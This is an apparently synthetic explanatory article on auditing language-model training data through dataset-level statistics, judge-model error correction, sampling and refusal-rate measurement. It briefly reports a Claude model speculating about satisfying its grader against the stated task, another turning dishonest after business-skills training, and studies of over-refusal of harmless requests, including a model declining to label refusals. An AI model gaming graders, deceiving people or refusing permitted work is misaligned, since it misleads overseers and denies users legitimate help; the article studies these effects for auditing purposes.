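# Dataset-level statistics and distribution comparison for auditing the training data of language models

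## What can a whole dataset show that single examples cannot?

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no settled way of answering people. In post-training, developers train the model further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. This post-training data shapes how long its answers are, how confident they sound, what it refuses, and which opinions it offers.

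Someone who wants to know how a training dataset will affect a model can check the data before the training run. In per-example review, a person or a program judges whether each example is acceptable on its own. Dataset-level statistics are numbers computed over the whole dataset, such as the share of answers that refuse a request. They can reveal patterns that per-example review misses, however carefully the reviewer reads.

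### How training uses the examples

*WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model saw in training, describes three techniques in wide use. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example pairs a prompt x with a response y, and training adjusts the model so that it imitates the response. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, SFT minimises

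−Σ log π(y|x)

over all the examples. Every example adds one term to the sum, so an answer of a kind that turns up often pulls harder than an answer of a kind that turns up rarely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually comes after SFT and needs a different sort of data. Its examples are preference pairs: one prompt with two answers, a chosen one (y⁺) and a rejected one (y⁻). For each pair the loss is

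−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π₀ is the model as it stood before DPO began, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The remaining technique, reinforcement learning, has the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO generates no new answers during training. SFT does not either, so with both methods an auditor can examine everything the model will imitate or prefer before training starts. In reinforcement learning, only the prompts and the scoring rules exist in advance.

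Preference pairs come about in more than one way. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, collected answers from several models and had another language model rank them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) replaced that ranking with a cruder rule, under which the larger of two models supplies the chosen answer and the smaller one the rejected answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, contains an experiment with pairs of the cruder kind that anyone auditing preference data ought to know. The chosen answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. When the developers simply continued SFT on the chosen answers, the average benchmark score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used the same kind of chosen answers in DPO, against the weak rejected ones, it rose to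 72.9. The lesson in a preference pair lies in the contrast, and a reviewer who reads only the chosen side has looked at half of it. (The developers themselves filtered only the chosen side, on the reasoning that a bad rejected answer may sharpen the contrast.)

### Who checks the data

Nobody reads all of a large training dataset. The SFT dataset for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 holds 2,152,112 examples and its DPO dataset holds 259,922 pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). At one example a minute, eight hours a day, one reader would need about 4,500 working days for the SFT examples. Datasets of this size are not unusual. An Arabic–English model in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) was trained on about 2.94 million prompt–response pairs and 195,000 preference pairs.

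Programs therefore do most of the checking, and most of them work one example at a time. Olmo 3's filters for its reasoning data drop an example if its licence is unclear, its reasoning is unfinished, it repeats itself too much, or it names another company's model. Rules like these can change the make-up of a dataset as well as its size. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* discarded every SFT example with a missing or empty message, which removed 207,771 examples, almost a tenth of the total. If the malformed examples came mainly from one source, the model saw much less of that source than the published mix would suggest, and no one could tell this from any single deletion.

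Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the company's language models, describes automatic deduplication and classification of training data, as well as crowd workers who choose between answers and test for safety. It also describes a review of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which an earlier Claude model summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or worrying conduct. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the stated task. A person who read 20 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one such episode.

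The earlier Claude model was acting there as a judge model, which is a language model that developers prompt to label or score texts. The prompt normally contains the text and a rubric describing what to look for. For instance, in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) had a judge score answers 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly they showed a given behaviour, and then averaged the scores. Developers can use a judge to review examples one by one and delete those that score badly, or they can keep every example and count the labels. Judges make mistakes, which carry over into the count.

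Counting sometimes reveals problems that no filter was designed to catch. While assembling general chat prompts for reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's developers counted the fictional characters in an intermediate set of 57,819 examples. One character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times and another, Monika, 1,243 times. A single request to role-play Natsuki is ordinary, but more than a thousand of them is odd in training data for a general assistant, and the developers cut each character to at most ten mentions.

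### A lean that no single answer shows

The same can happen with opinions, where it is harder to spot. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 answers to open policy questions, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, every answer is defensible, but 620 favour more regulation and 380 favour less. A consistent lean like this, present in the collection but not in any single example, is a tilt.

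Per-example review cannot find a lean that appears only when the answers are tallied. A reviewer who judges whether each answer is acceptable will approve a thousand of them without detecting the lean, and reviewing a million more the same way would not help.

If each of the 1,000 answers were equally likely to fall on either side, independently of the rest, the number favouring regulation would average 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16. The actual count is 620, about 7.6 standard deviations above that average, so the dataset's lean is very unlikely to be due to chance.

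If the reviewer tallies only 20 answers picked at random, about 12 will favour regulation. An evenly split dataset would give 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so the reviewer has learned very little. If the reviewer raised the alarm only at 15 or more, an evenly split dataset would trigger a false alarm about 2% of the time, but the reviewer would miss the tilted dataset five times out of six. To catch this tilt four times in five with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the reviewer would have to tally a little over a hundred answers.

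Even with the full count, the figure of 7.6 standard deviations assumes independent answers. Post-training answers often are not independent, because one model may have written them all from a few templates. If the 1,000 answers were reworkings of 50 originals, each keeping its original's side, the same 62% would be only about 1.7 standard deviations from even. Standard deviations also measure how sure one can be that a lean exists, but are a poor measure of its size. In a dataset as large as Olmo 3's SFT set, a split of 50.3 to 49.7 would be as many standard deviations from even as the 62% is here, and few people would care about a lean that small. The calculation also assumes that 500 answers on each side is the right baseline. On some policy questions the evidence favours one side, and an even split would itself be a distortion.

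SFT is likely to teach a model this tilt. If the model has no other cue to which side an answer will fall on, and p is the probability it gives to the favoured side, then its average loss on that choice is −0.62 log p − 0.38 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.62. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the proportions in the data, even if nobody chose them.

DPO can go further and amplify a modest lean in the preference data. In a simplified case, each prompt has only two possible answers, one for regulation and one against, and the chosen answer favours regulation in 62% of the pairs. The loss is then lowest when β times the shift in the model's log-odds equals log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the log-odds shift by 4.9, and a model that began evenly split ends up favouring regulation more than 99% of the time. Real answers are more varied, and real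 runs stop before reaching this limit. Olmo 3's developers, for example, make a single pass over their pairs and found it important to stop early.

Length bias is a familiar example from real preference data. Olmo 3's developers observe that the usual methods of building preference data tend to produce wordy models, and they adjusted their own pairs to reduce the bias. No one would reject a single pair because its chosen answer is longer, so the bias becomes visible only when chosen answers are longer across many pairs.

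### What an audit can ask

An auditor can ask three separate questions about a dataset. The first is what the data contains. An auditor might find, for example, that 62% of the policy answers favour regulation. The second is how the data differs from a reference dataset, which is another collection chosen for comparison, such as the data used to train the previous version of the model. If the figure there was 61%, the tilt was already there; if it was 50%, something in the new data changed. The third is what a model will learn from the data, which is usually the reason for the audit.

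Dataset-level statistics directly measure what the data contains and how it differs from other data, within the limits of sampling and labelling. They can only be used to infer what a model will learn. The calculations above were such inferences, and they gave 62% for one training method and 99% for another from the same share. They also did not cover whether a model that leans toward regulation would change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

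Inferring a model's behavior from its training data can fail. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) fine-tuned models on samples that looked harmless and found that the models came to prefer particular things, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan. Checks for keywords and for meaning gave almost the same result, close to zero, for these samples and for normal ones. In one model, training on either kind of data lowered the preference for New York City, although the harmless-looking samples usually raise such preferences. An auditor relying on those checks would have had no warning of the shifts or their direction.

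The direct way to learn how data affects a model is to train on it and examine the result. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* did this for a small addition to its mix, about 2,800 prompt–response pairs and 5,400 preference pairs. It compared three models: one trained without the additions, one with only the new SFT examples, and one with both. This measures the effect but requires a full post-training run for each model. The new SFT examples made up only about 0.1% of the SFT data, so adding them would barely have changed a statistic computed over the whole mix. That is a good reason to compute statistics for each source as well as in total.

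Developers sometimes discover a harmful effect of their training data only after releasing a model. Claude Opus 4.7 went on general release on April 16, 2026, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Six weeks later, in the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic disclosed that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Ye and colleagues, who later deliberately built thousands of datasets with surprising side effects, describe the material as a business-skills dataset that looked like ordinary post-training data unrelated to honesty, and say its effect was discovered after deployment.

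Anthropic's own wording is slightly different: it refers to "training" and "training environments", and gives no date for the discovery. This matters for auditing because an auditor could have counted how often the seller bluffed or held something back if the material was a file of finished answers. Reinforcement learning environments would have contained no answers until the model produced them, so the counting would have had to happen during the run. Anthropic does not describe the examples, so we can only guess whether such a count would have stood out.

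Anthropic responded by removing the training altogether for Opus 4.8. The misconduct did not recur in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. But scammers fooled the model more easily and it struck worse deals. Its final balance at the highest effort setting was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says it is working on training that would restore the business ability without the dishonesty.

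## How is the rate of a trait estimated, and how far can the number be trusted?

To estimate how often sellers in the training data bluff, a reviewer starts with a rubric that defines a bluff and settles borderline cases, such as a seller who keeps quiet about a fault. The reviewer then draws a random sample of answers and has a judge model label each one yes or no. The reviewer also labels some of the answers by hand, uses those labels to correct the judge's count, and reports the result with an interval around it. How far the number can be trusted usually depends on the hand labels, even though the judge does most of the labelling.

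### Sampling error

If a share p of n randomly drawn answers has the trait, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples, the interval p ± 1.96 standard errors contains the rate in the whole dataset. If a judge flags 6% of 10,000 answers, the estimate is that it would flag 6% ± 0.5 points of the whole dataset. The size of the dataset hardly affects this margin, so a sample of 10,000 is almost as informative about two million examples as about two hundred thousand. The sample does have to be random, because developers often store examples source by source, and the first 10,000 lines may all come from one source.

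The formula fails for very rare traits. If 50 answers contain no bluffs, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the dataset has none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a rate of 1% becomes implausible at the 5% level only after 299 independent trials without a hit.

Sampling more heavily where a rare trait is likely turns up more examples of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to measure rule-breaking content on its platform. The company oversamples items that another model scores as risky, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection to remove the distortion that oversampling causes. Oversampling raised the share of violations in the samples six- to elevenfold.

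### Correcting the judge's count

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of answers with the trait that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of answers without the trait that it passes. If θ is the true rate, the judge flags Se × θ correctly and (1 − Sp)(1 − θ) by mistake, so the observed rate is

p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp), and therefore

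θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 flags bluffing in 6% of the answers in one dataset and 4% in another. The corrected rates are 0.03/0.87, or 3.4%, and 0.01/0.87, or 1.1%. Bluffing is therefore three times as common in the first dataset as in the second after correction, compared with 1.5 times in the raw figures. Almost half the flags in the first dataset and about three-quarters of those in the second are false, even though the judge wrongly flags only 3% of honest answers.

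For rare traits, the judge's specificity matters far more than its sensitivity. Dobi and colleagues point out that if one item in a thousand breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand, about half its hits are false. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The bluffing example was well above that threshold.

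The correction can also produce a negative rate, which is impossible. With a specificity of 0.97, this happens whenever the observed rate is below 3%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. If the judge flags nothing, the formula cannot give a useful estimate, and *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that only independent human labels can then bound the true rate.

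An honest interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge. If the judge alone labels n answers, and people check h₁ answers that have the trait and h₀ that lack it, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/h₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/h₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 answers from the first dataset, and a person labels another 500 picked at random and finds 17 bluffs. The corrected rate of 3.4% then has an interval of roughly ±1.9 points. Having the judge label a million answers would only narrow this to ±1.8, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, which is estimated from the 483 hand-checked answers that were not bluffs. An interval of ±0.5 points would include the sampling error in the judge's flag rate but leave out the uncertainty about how often the judge is wrong.

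The measured error rates also depend on how people choose and label the checked answers. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) audited one automatic scorer on two samples. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect scorer, was 0.669 on a sample enriched with difficult cases and 0.916 on a balanced sample. The difficult cases are useful for finding faults, but they would give the wrong error rates for ordinary data. People should also label without seeing the judge's verdict, because seeing it makes them more likely to agree with it. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict.

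### When the judge errs differently on two datasets

The calculation above used one pair of error rates for both datasets. Suppose the judge's specificity is really 0.99 on the second dataset, two points higher than on the first, perhaps because the sellers in it joke less and give the judge fewer harmless exaggerations to misread. The second dataset's corrected rate becomes 0.03/0.89, or 3.4%, and the difference between the datasets disappears. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in specificity, a reviewer would need about 765 hand-checked honest answers from each dataset.

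Crayton's scorer labelled whether models made unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, under six kinds of prompt. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt to 33.3% under another. With 48 answers per kind, Crayton could not rule out that the underlying rates were equal. A larger audit of 300 matched cases gives firmer evidence that the measured difference between kinds of prompt depends on the labeller. One difference was 9.3 points under the scorer's labels but 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero, when a second model relabelled the same answers. Two other differences kept their direction. Because the second labeller was also a language model, the audit does not show which labeller is right.

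Correcting a judge's labels with the same error rates for every model can increase the error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions where the true accuracies were known. The first model was 4.8 points better, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with a single set of error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell the first model's right answers from its wrong ones (Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09, against 0.38 for the other model). The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The errors were much smaller on mathematics questions, which the judge handled better.

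A labeller with high overall accuracy can still distort a comparison between groups. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a labeller with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62 for a true effect of 1.0. Two labellers with higher overall accuracy, whose errors fell mainly in one of the groups, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. A reviewer comparing two datasets should therefore hand-check labels from both and publish the labeller's sensitivity and specificity on each.

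### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

Once people have labelled some answers from the dataset itself, there is a more direct way to use their work. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, measures how far the judge overcounts on the hand-checked answers and subtracts that amount from its rate on the rest:

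estimate = (judge's rate on unchecked answers) − (judge's rate − human rate on checked answers)

In the first bluffing dataset, the judge flags 6% of the 10,000 unchecked answers. If it also flags 30 of the 500 checked answers, where the person found 17, it overcounts by 13 in 500, or 2.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.4%. This method doesn't require estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It also works for average scores and for quantities such as medians and regression coefficients.

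A refinement called PPI++, from *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight λ:

estimate = human rate on checked answers + λ × (judge's rate on unchecked − judge's rate on checked)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The data determine the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. For the bluffing example, the variance formulas give these approximate 95% intervals around 3.4%:

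| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | ±1.6 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 points |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.49) | ±1.2 points |

Adding 10,000 machine labels and correcting them by sensitivity and specificity gives a wider interval than using the human labels alone. With PPI++, the machine labels help about as much as another 370 human labels would.

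Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the same ordering of the three corrections holds in large samples for any imperfect judge that beats chance. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, revealing a tenth of the votes and estimating the rest. For several combinations of judge and chatbots, the 90% interval around the judge's raw rate never contained the true value in 1,000 trials. The sensitivity-and-specificity intervals always contained it, but at 76 to 96 points they were too wide to be useful. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about as often as they should. The judges here were weak, which exaggerates the contrast.

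Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the older correction, because prediction-powered inference assumes that the trait is equally common in the checked and unchecked data. If the hand labels come from an old collection where the trait was more common, the estimate is biased, whereas the older correction remains valid as long as the judge's error rates have not changed. A dataset audit can easily avoid this bias, because the reviewer has the whole dataset and can pick the answers to check at random. PPI++ with a fresh hand-checked sample from each dataset is therefore the better default. Someone who has to reuse old labels needs the older correction, and has to defend the assumption that the error rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on that assumption when it applied error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs, and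 called it plausible but untested for the pairs written by people.

None of these methods greatly reduces the number of human labels needed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) replicated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and checked what researchers would have concluded about 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models tested, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The false positive rate was around 10% with 100 human labels alone, but 30–40% when researchers added uncorrected machine labels. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but they increased the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. Models have improved since 2025, which should help somewhat, but labelling accuracy explained little of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, and a result's closeness to the significance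 threshold was a better predictor.

### How many answers a comparison needs

The number of answers to sample from each dataset depends on the smallest difference the reviewer wants to be able to find. For a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power), the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 4% rate from a 6% rate takes about 1,860 answers per dataset if the labels are perfect. A judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 would flag 6.5% and 8.2% of answers instead. These rates are closer together and noisier, so the reviewer would need about 3,500 answers per dataset, even if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

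Answers that share a prompt template tend to resemble one another, so each additional one brings less information. The design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys, measures the loss. If every template supplies m answers, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between templates. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the variance grows by this factor and the interval by its square root. With ten answers per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 1,860 answers become about 3,530. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied whom language models name in their answers, measured a ρ of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt. That gives a design effect of 5.90, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. In the hypothetical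 policy dataset where 50 originals each had 20 reworkings on the same side, ρ was 1 and the design effect was 20.

In practice, templates rarely produce equal numbers of answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation within each group from the data, so they work for groups of any size.

A reviewer who picks individual answers at random from the whole file, and only wants the rate in that file, can use the simple formula even if many answers share a template. The design effect is needed when the reviewer samples whole templates or blocks of the file, or when the question is about the process behind the data, such as whether a new way of generating answers leads to more bluffing. If two datasets contain answers to the same prompts, the reviewer can compare the answers within each prompt. This removes the variation between prompts,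 so applying a design effect would make the interval too wide. *Who Gets Named* compared models in this way.

### The prompt mix and the reference dataset

Two datasets whose answers follow the same policy can still have different rates of a trait because their prompts differ. Suppose that in both, the answers refuse 2% of ordinary prompts and 40% of risky ones, but risky prompts make up 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other. The overall refusal rates are 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6% and 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. Someone who saw only these overall rates would think the answers in the first dataset were more than twice as cautious.

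The mix of prompts can also hide a difference between datasets. A dataset with refusal rates of 3% on ordinary prompts and 60% on risky ones is stricter on both, but if 1.6% of its prompts are risky, its overall refusal rate is again 3.9%.

The remedy is to stratify by computing the rate separately for each kind of prompt. If a single figure is necessary, the reviewer can average these rates using the same weights for both datasets. The two datasets in the first example have equal average rates under any shared set of weights. Matching goes further by pairing each prompt in one dataset with a similar prompt in the other and discarding prompts that have no partner. Both methods correct only for the prompt differences that the reviewer has recorded. If the prompts labeled risky are riskier in one dataset than in the other, a gap between the rates will remain.

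The judge's error rates may also differ between kinds of prompt. If they do, the reviewer should check some answers of each kind by hand. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, borderline labelling decisions and shifts in the mix of topics change their daily figures more than sampling error does.

The unadjusted totals are still worth keeping because they describe what the model will be trained on, while the stratified rates describe how a given prompt tends to be answered. Nearly a tenth of the examples in the first dataset contain refusals, and this may affect a model trained on it whatever the reason for them.

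The right reference dataset depends on the question. Comparison with the previous model's training data shows what has changed since, but not any bias the two datasets share. To isolate the effect of a new answer-writing model, the best reference is another model's answers to the same prompts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this design on 1,000 chat prompts and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. When they had several references, they compared the target with whichever had the highest rate of a trait, so the trait counted as distinctive only if it was more common in the target than in all the others. A public dataset from elsewhere is the easiest reference to obtain, but the comparison is the hardest to interpret because the dataset usually differs from the target in prompts,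 length and date at once.

### Testing many traits at once

An audit usually tests more than one trait. A difference is significant at the 0.05 level when the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large if the two rates were equal, is below 0.05. If a reviewer tests 60 traits and the datasets differ in none of them, three will show a significant difference on average. If the tests are independent, there is a 95% chance of at least one false finding.

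The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, however the traits are related. Distinguishing a rate of 4% from one of 6% then takes about 4,150 answers per dataset instead of 1,860. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and loses slightly less power, because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. Crayton applied Holm's method to 15 comparisons of false-positive rates, which raised the p-value of the largest gap, 32.5 points, from about 0.01 to 0.157.

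A reviewer screening for traits to examine more closely can usually tolerate a few false leads. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The reviewer sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than (its rank/k) × 0.05, and reports that trait and all those before it. With 60 traits, the tenth-smallest p-value is compared with 0.0083, ten times the Bonferroni threshold. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

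All of these remedies require counting every test, including those that used rubrics and judges someone later abandoned. Baumann and colleagues could choose among their 18 models and a handful of reworded prompts to get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. The reviewer can guard against this by fixing the rubric and the judge in advance, or by exploring one half of the dataset freely and testing any findings on the other half.

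## What do refusal, hedging, stance and sentiment rates reveal?

A reviewer can estimate a rate precisely and still learn little from it. "Refuses" and "hedges" each have several reasonable definitions, and the same dataset can have a high rate under one and a low rate under another. A trait found in 10% of the training answers may also appear in far more or far less than 10% of the trained model's answers. Researchers have measured these rates in datasets more often than they have tested whether the rates predict the model's behavior.

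### Refusal

Suppose a user asks for a medicine's side effects and maximum dose, and the answer lists the side effects but declines to state the dose. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, would count this as a refusal because the answer openly declines part of the request. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, would count it as compliance, because they told their judge model to label an answer as a refusal only if it supplies none of the requested information. The definitions also differ on evasions. If an answer only suggests asking a pharmacist, without openly declining, An and colleagues would count it as a refusal, while von Recum and colleagues would exclude it.

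An and colleagues' judge correctly labelled 118 of 120 test answers, half of which they had chosen to be tricky. This is good evidence that it can measure models that refuse most of the time, but weak evidence that it can count rare refusals in a dataset, where false positives matter most. Only 60 of the test answers were compliant, so even if the judge had labelled all of those correctly, its false-positive rate could plausibly be 4%.

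The reasons for refusals matter as much as their number. In December 2024, von Recum and colleagues separated "should not" refusals from "cannot" refusals. In a "should not" refusal, the model declines something it could do because the request is illegal, dangerous, private or sexually explicit, or because the developer has forbidden it. In a "cannot" refusal, the model says it is unable to comply because it can't draw, the question rests on a false premise, or the event happened after its training data ends. If refusals rise from 3% to 5% of a dataset, an auditor needs to know which type has increased. An increase in "should not" refusals suggests the trained model will be more cautious, while more "cannot" refusals might teach it to admit ignorance or to deny abilities it has. For example, a model that can process images might learn to say "I can't see images" from answers written by a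 model that couldn't.

Von Recum and colleagues distinguished 16 categories and 992 narrower scenarios under these two headings. The categories overlap. For example, a request for a video showing the first 10³⁰ digits of π exceeds both the model's skill and the kinds of output it can produce.

Researchers collected 8,650 refusals from public post-training and chat datasets, more than half of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They started with a few known refusals, searched for answers with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together), had a language model check the matches, and repeated the search. This method finds refusals efficiently but doesn't measure how common they are. It found 120 refusals in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, but nobody knows how many it missed, so dividing 120 by 52,000 doesn't give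 Alpaca's refusal rate.

Four annotators independently categorised 501 of the refusals. All four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases, and in about 10% they used four or more categories between them. Von Recum and colleagues had picked these refusals for variety, which exaggerates the disagreement. Many refusals also included no reason, so the annotators had to guess one from the request.

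The classifiers of the time did not do much better. The best one, a simple statistical model applied to embeddings, matched the annotators' majority choice 52% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. The simple model cost about half a cent per thousand answers, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Current judge models would probably score higher, but no judge can identify a reason that the answer doesn't give. Many of the confusions were between similar categories, such as legal compliance and intellectual property, so sorting answers into "cannot" and "should not" is probably more reliable than sorting them into all 16 categories.

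Von Recum and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 because it often refused to classify the refusals. Auditors can run into the same problem when they use a model as a judge. The judge is most likely to refuse when the requests are most dangerous, so auditors should separately count the answers it leaves unlabelled.

### From refusals in the data to refusals by the model

Unlike von Recum and colleagues, An and colleagues trained models on their data, and they varied the number of refusals. They took 1,000 answers from each of three instruction datasets and added 0, 100, 200 or 500 refusals to each set, making the added refusals 0%, 9%, 17% or 33% of the mix. They fine-tuned four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on each mix.

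Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the models refused 25% of unsafe requests with no added refusals, 78% with one hundred, 82% with an intermediate number and 85% with five hundred. For harmless requests worded like unsafe ones, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process, the corresponding rates were 7%, 15%, 18% and 19%. The first hundred refusals accounted for most of the increase in both rates.

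Neither set of figures resembles the share of refusals in the data. In the hypothetical policy dataset, the model learned the overall proportion because it had no other cue, but here the request is a cue. A model that learned the pattern perfectly would refuse every unsafe request and no others, whether refusals made up 9% of the data or 33%. The overall refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what SFT will teach, and the rates for each kind of prompt are a better one.

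What a model already knows also affects when it refuses. An and colleagues repeated the training with the prompts deleted, leaving only the answers. A learner with no other knowledge could only have learned to refuse at random. With answers from Dolly, a dataset written by people, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model refused 19%, 35%, 53% and 65% of unsafe requests as the number of refusals in the training data grew, and 11%, 14%, 25% and 18% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. The training refusals did mention reasons such as illegality, which gave some information about the deleted prompts, but the model must have supplied the rest from pretraining.

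Small differences between these figures mean little. Mistral 7B, trained on Dolly with the prompts included, refused 87% of unsafe requests after 100 added refusals, 67% after 200 and 87% again after 500. All the harmless test requests were chosen to look dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models began to refuse everyday questions.

Rewriting a dataset's refusals can also change a model's behaviour, even if the number of refusals stays the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) mixed 1,024 ordinary examples with 256 answers to unsafe requests and rewrote only those 256. Some versions began with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gave reasons. Others gave the reasons first, or included only the stock refusal or only the reasons. The table shows how often the resulting models fully answered harmless requests that sound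 dangerous, from a test called XSTest. Partial refusals and overcautious answers did not count.

| Form of the 256 safety answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 49% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 60% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 83% |

After training on answers that opened with the stock refusal, the Llama model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the training answers gave only reasons, without the stock refusal, it cheerfully gave instructions. Most of the improvement came with little increase in compliance with harmful requests. On two sets of such requests, Llama's compliance rose from 2% to 4–5% between the first and last rows of the table, while Mistral's rose more, from at most 1% to 6–8%.

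Neither of the obvious ways to count refusals would have predicted this. A search for phrases like "I can't help" would find them in about 20% of the first row's dataset and almost none of the fourth's, although both datasets produced models that refused at least 94% of harmful requests. A judge that follows An and colleagues' rule would count the 256 answers as refusals in every version, so it would report identical rates for datasets with very different effects. An auditor who wants to predict false refusals should also record how many refusals open with a stock phrase and how many give a reason specific to the request.

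### Hedging

Some "cannot" refusals resemble hedges, which are wordings that mark a claim as uncertain. "Nobody can know who will win the election" is a refusal because it gives no answer, while "The incumbent will probably win, though the polls are close" is a hedged answer.

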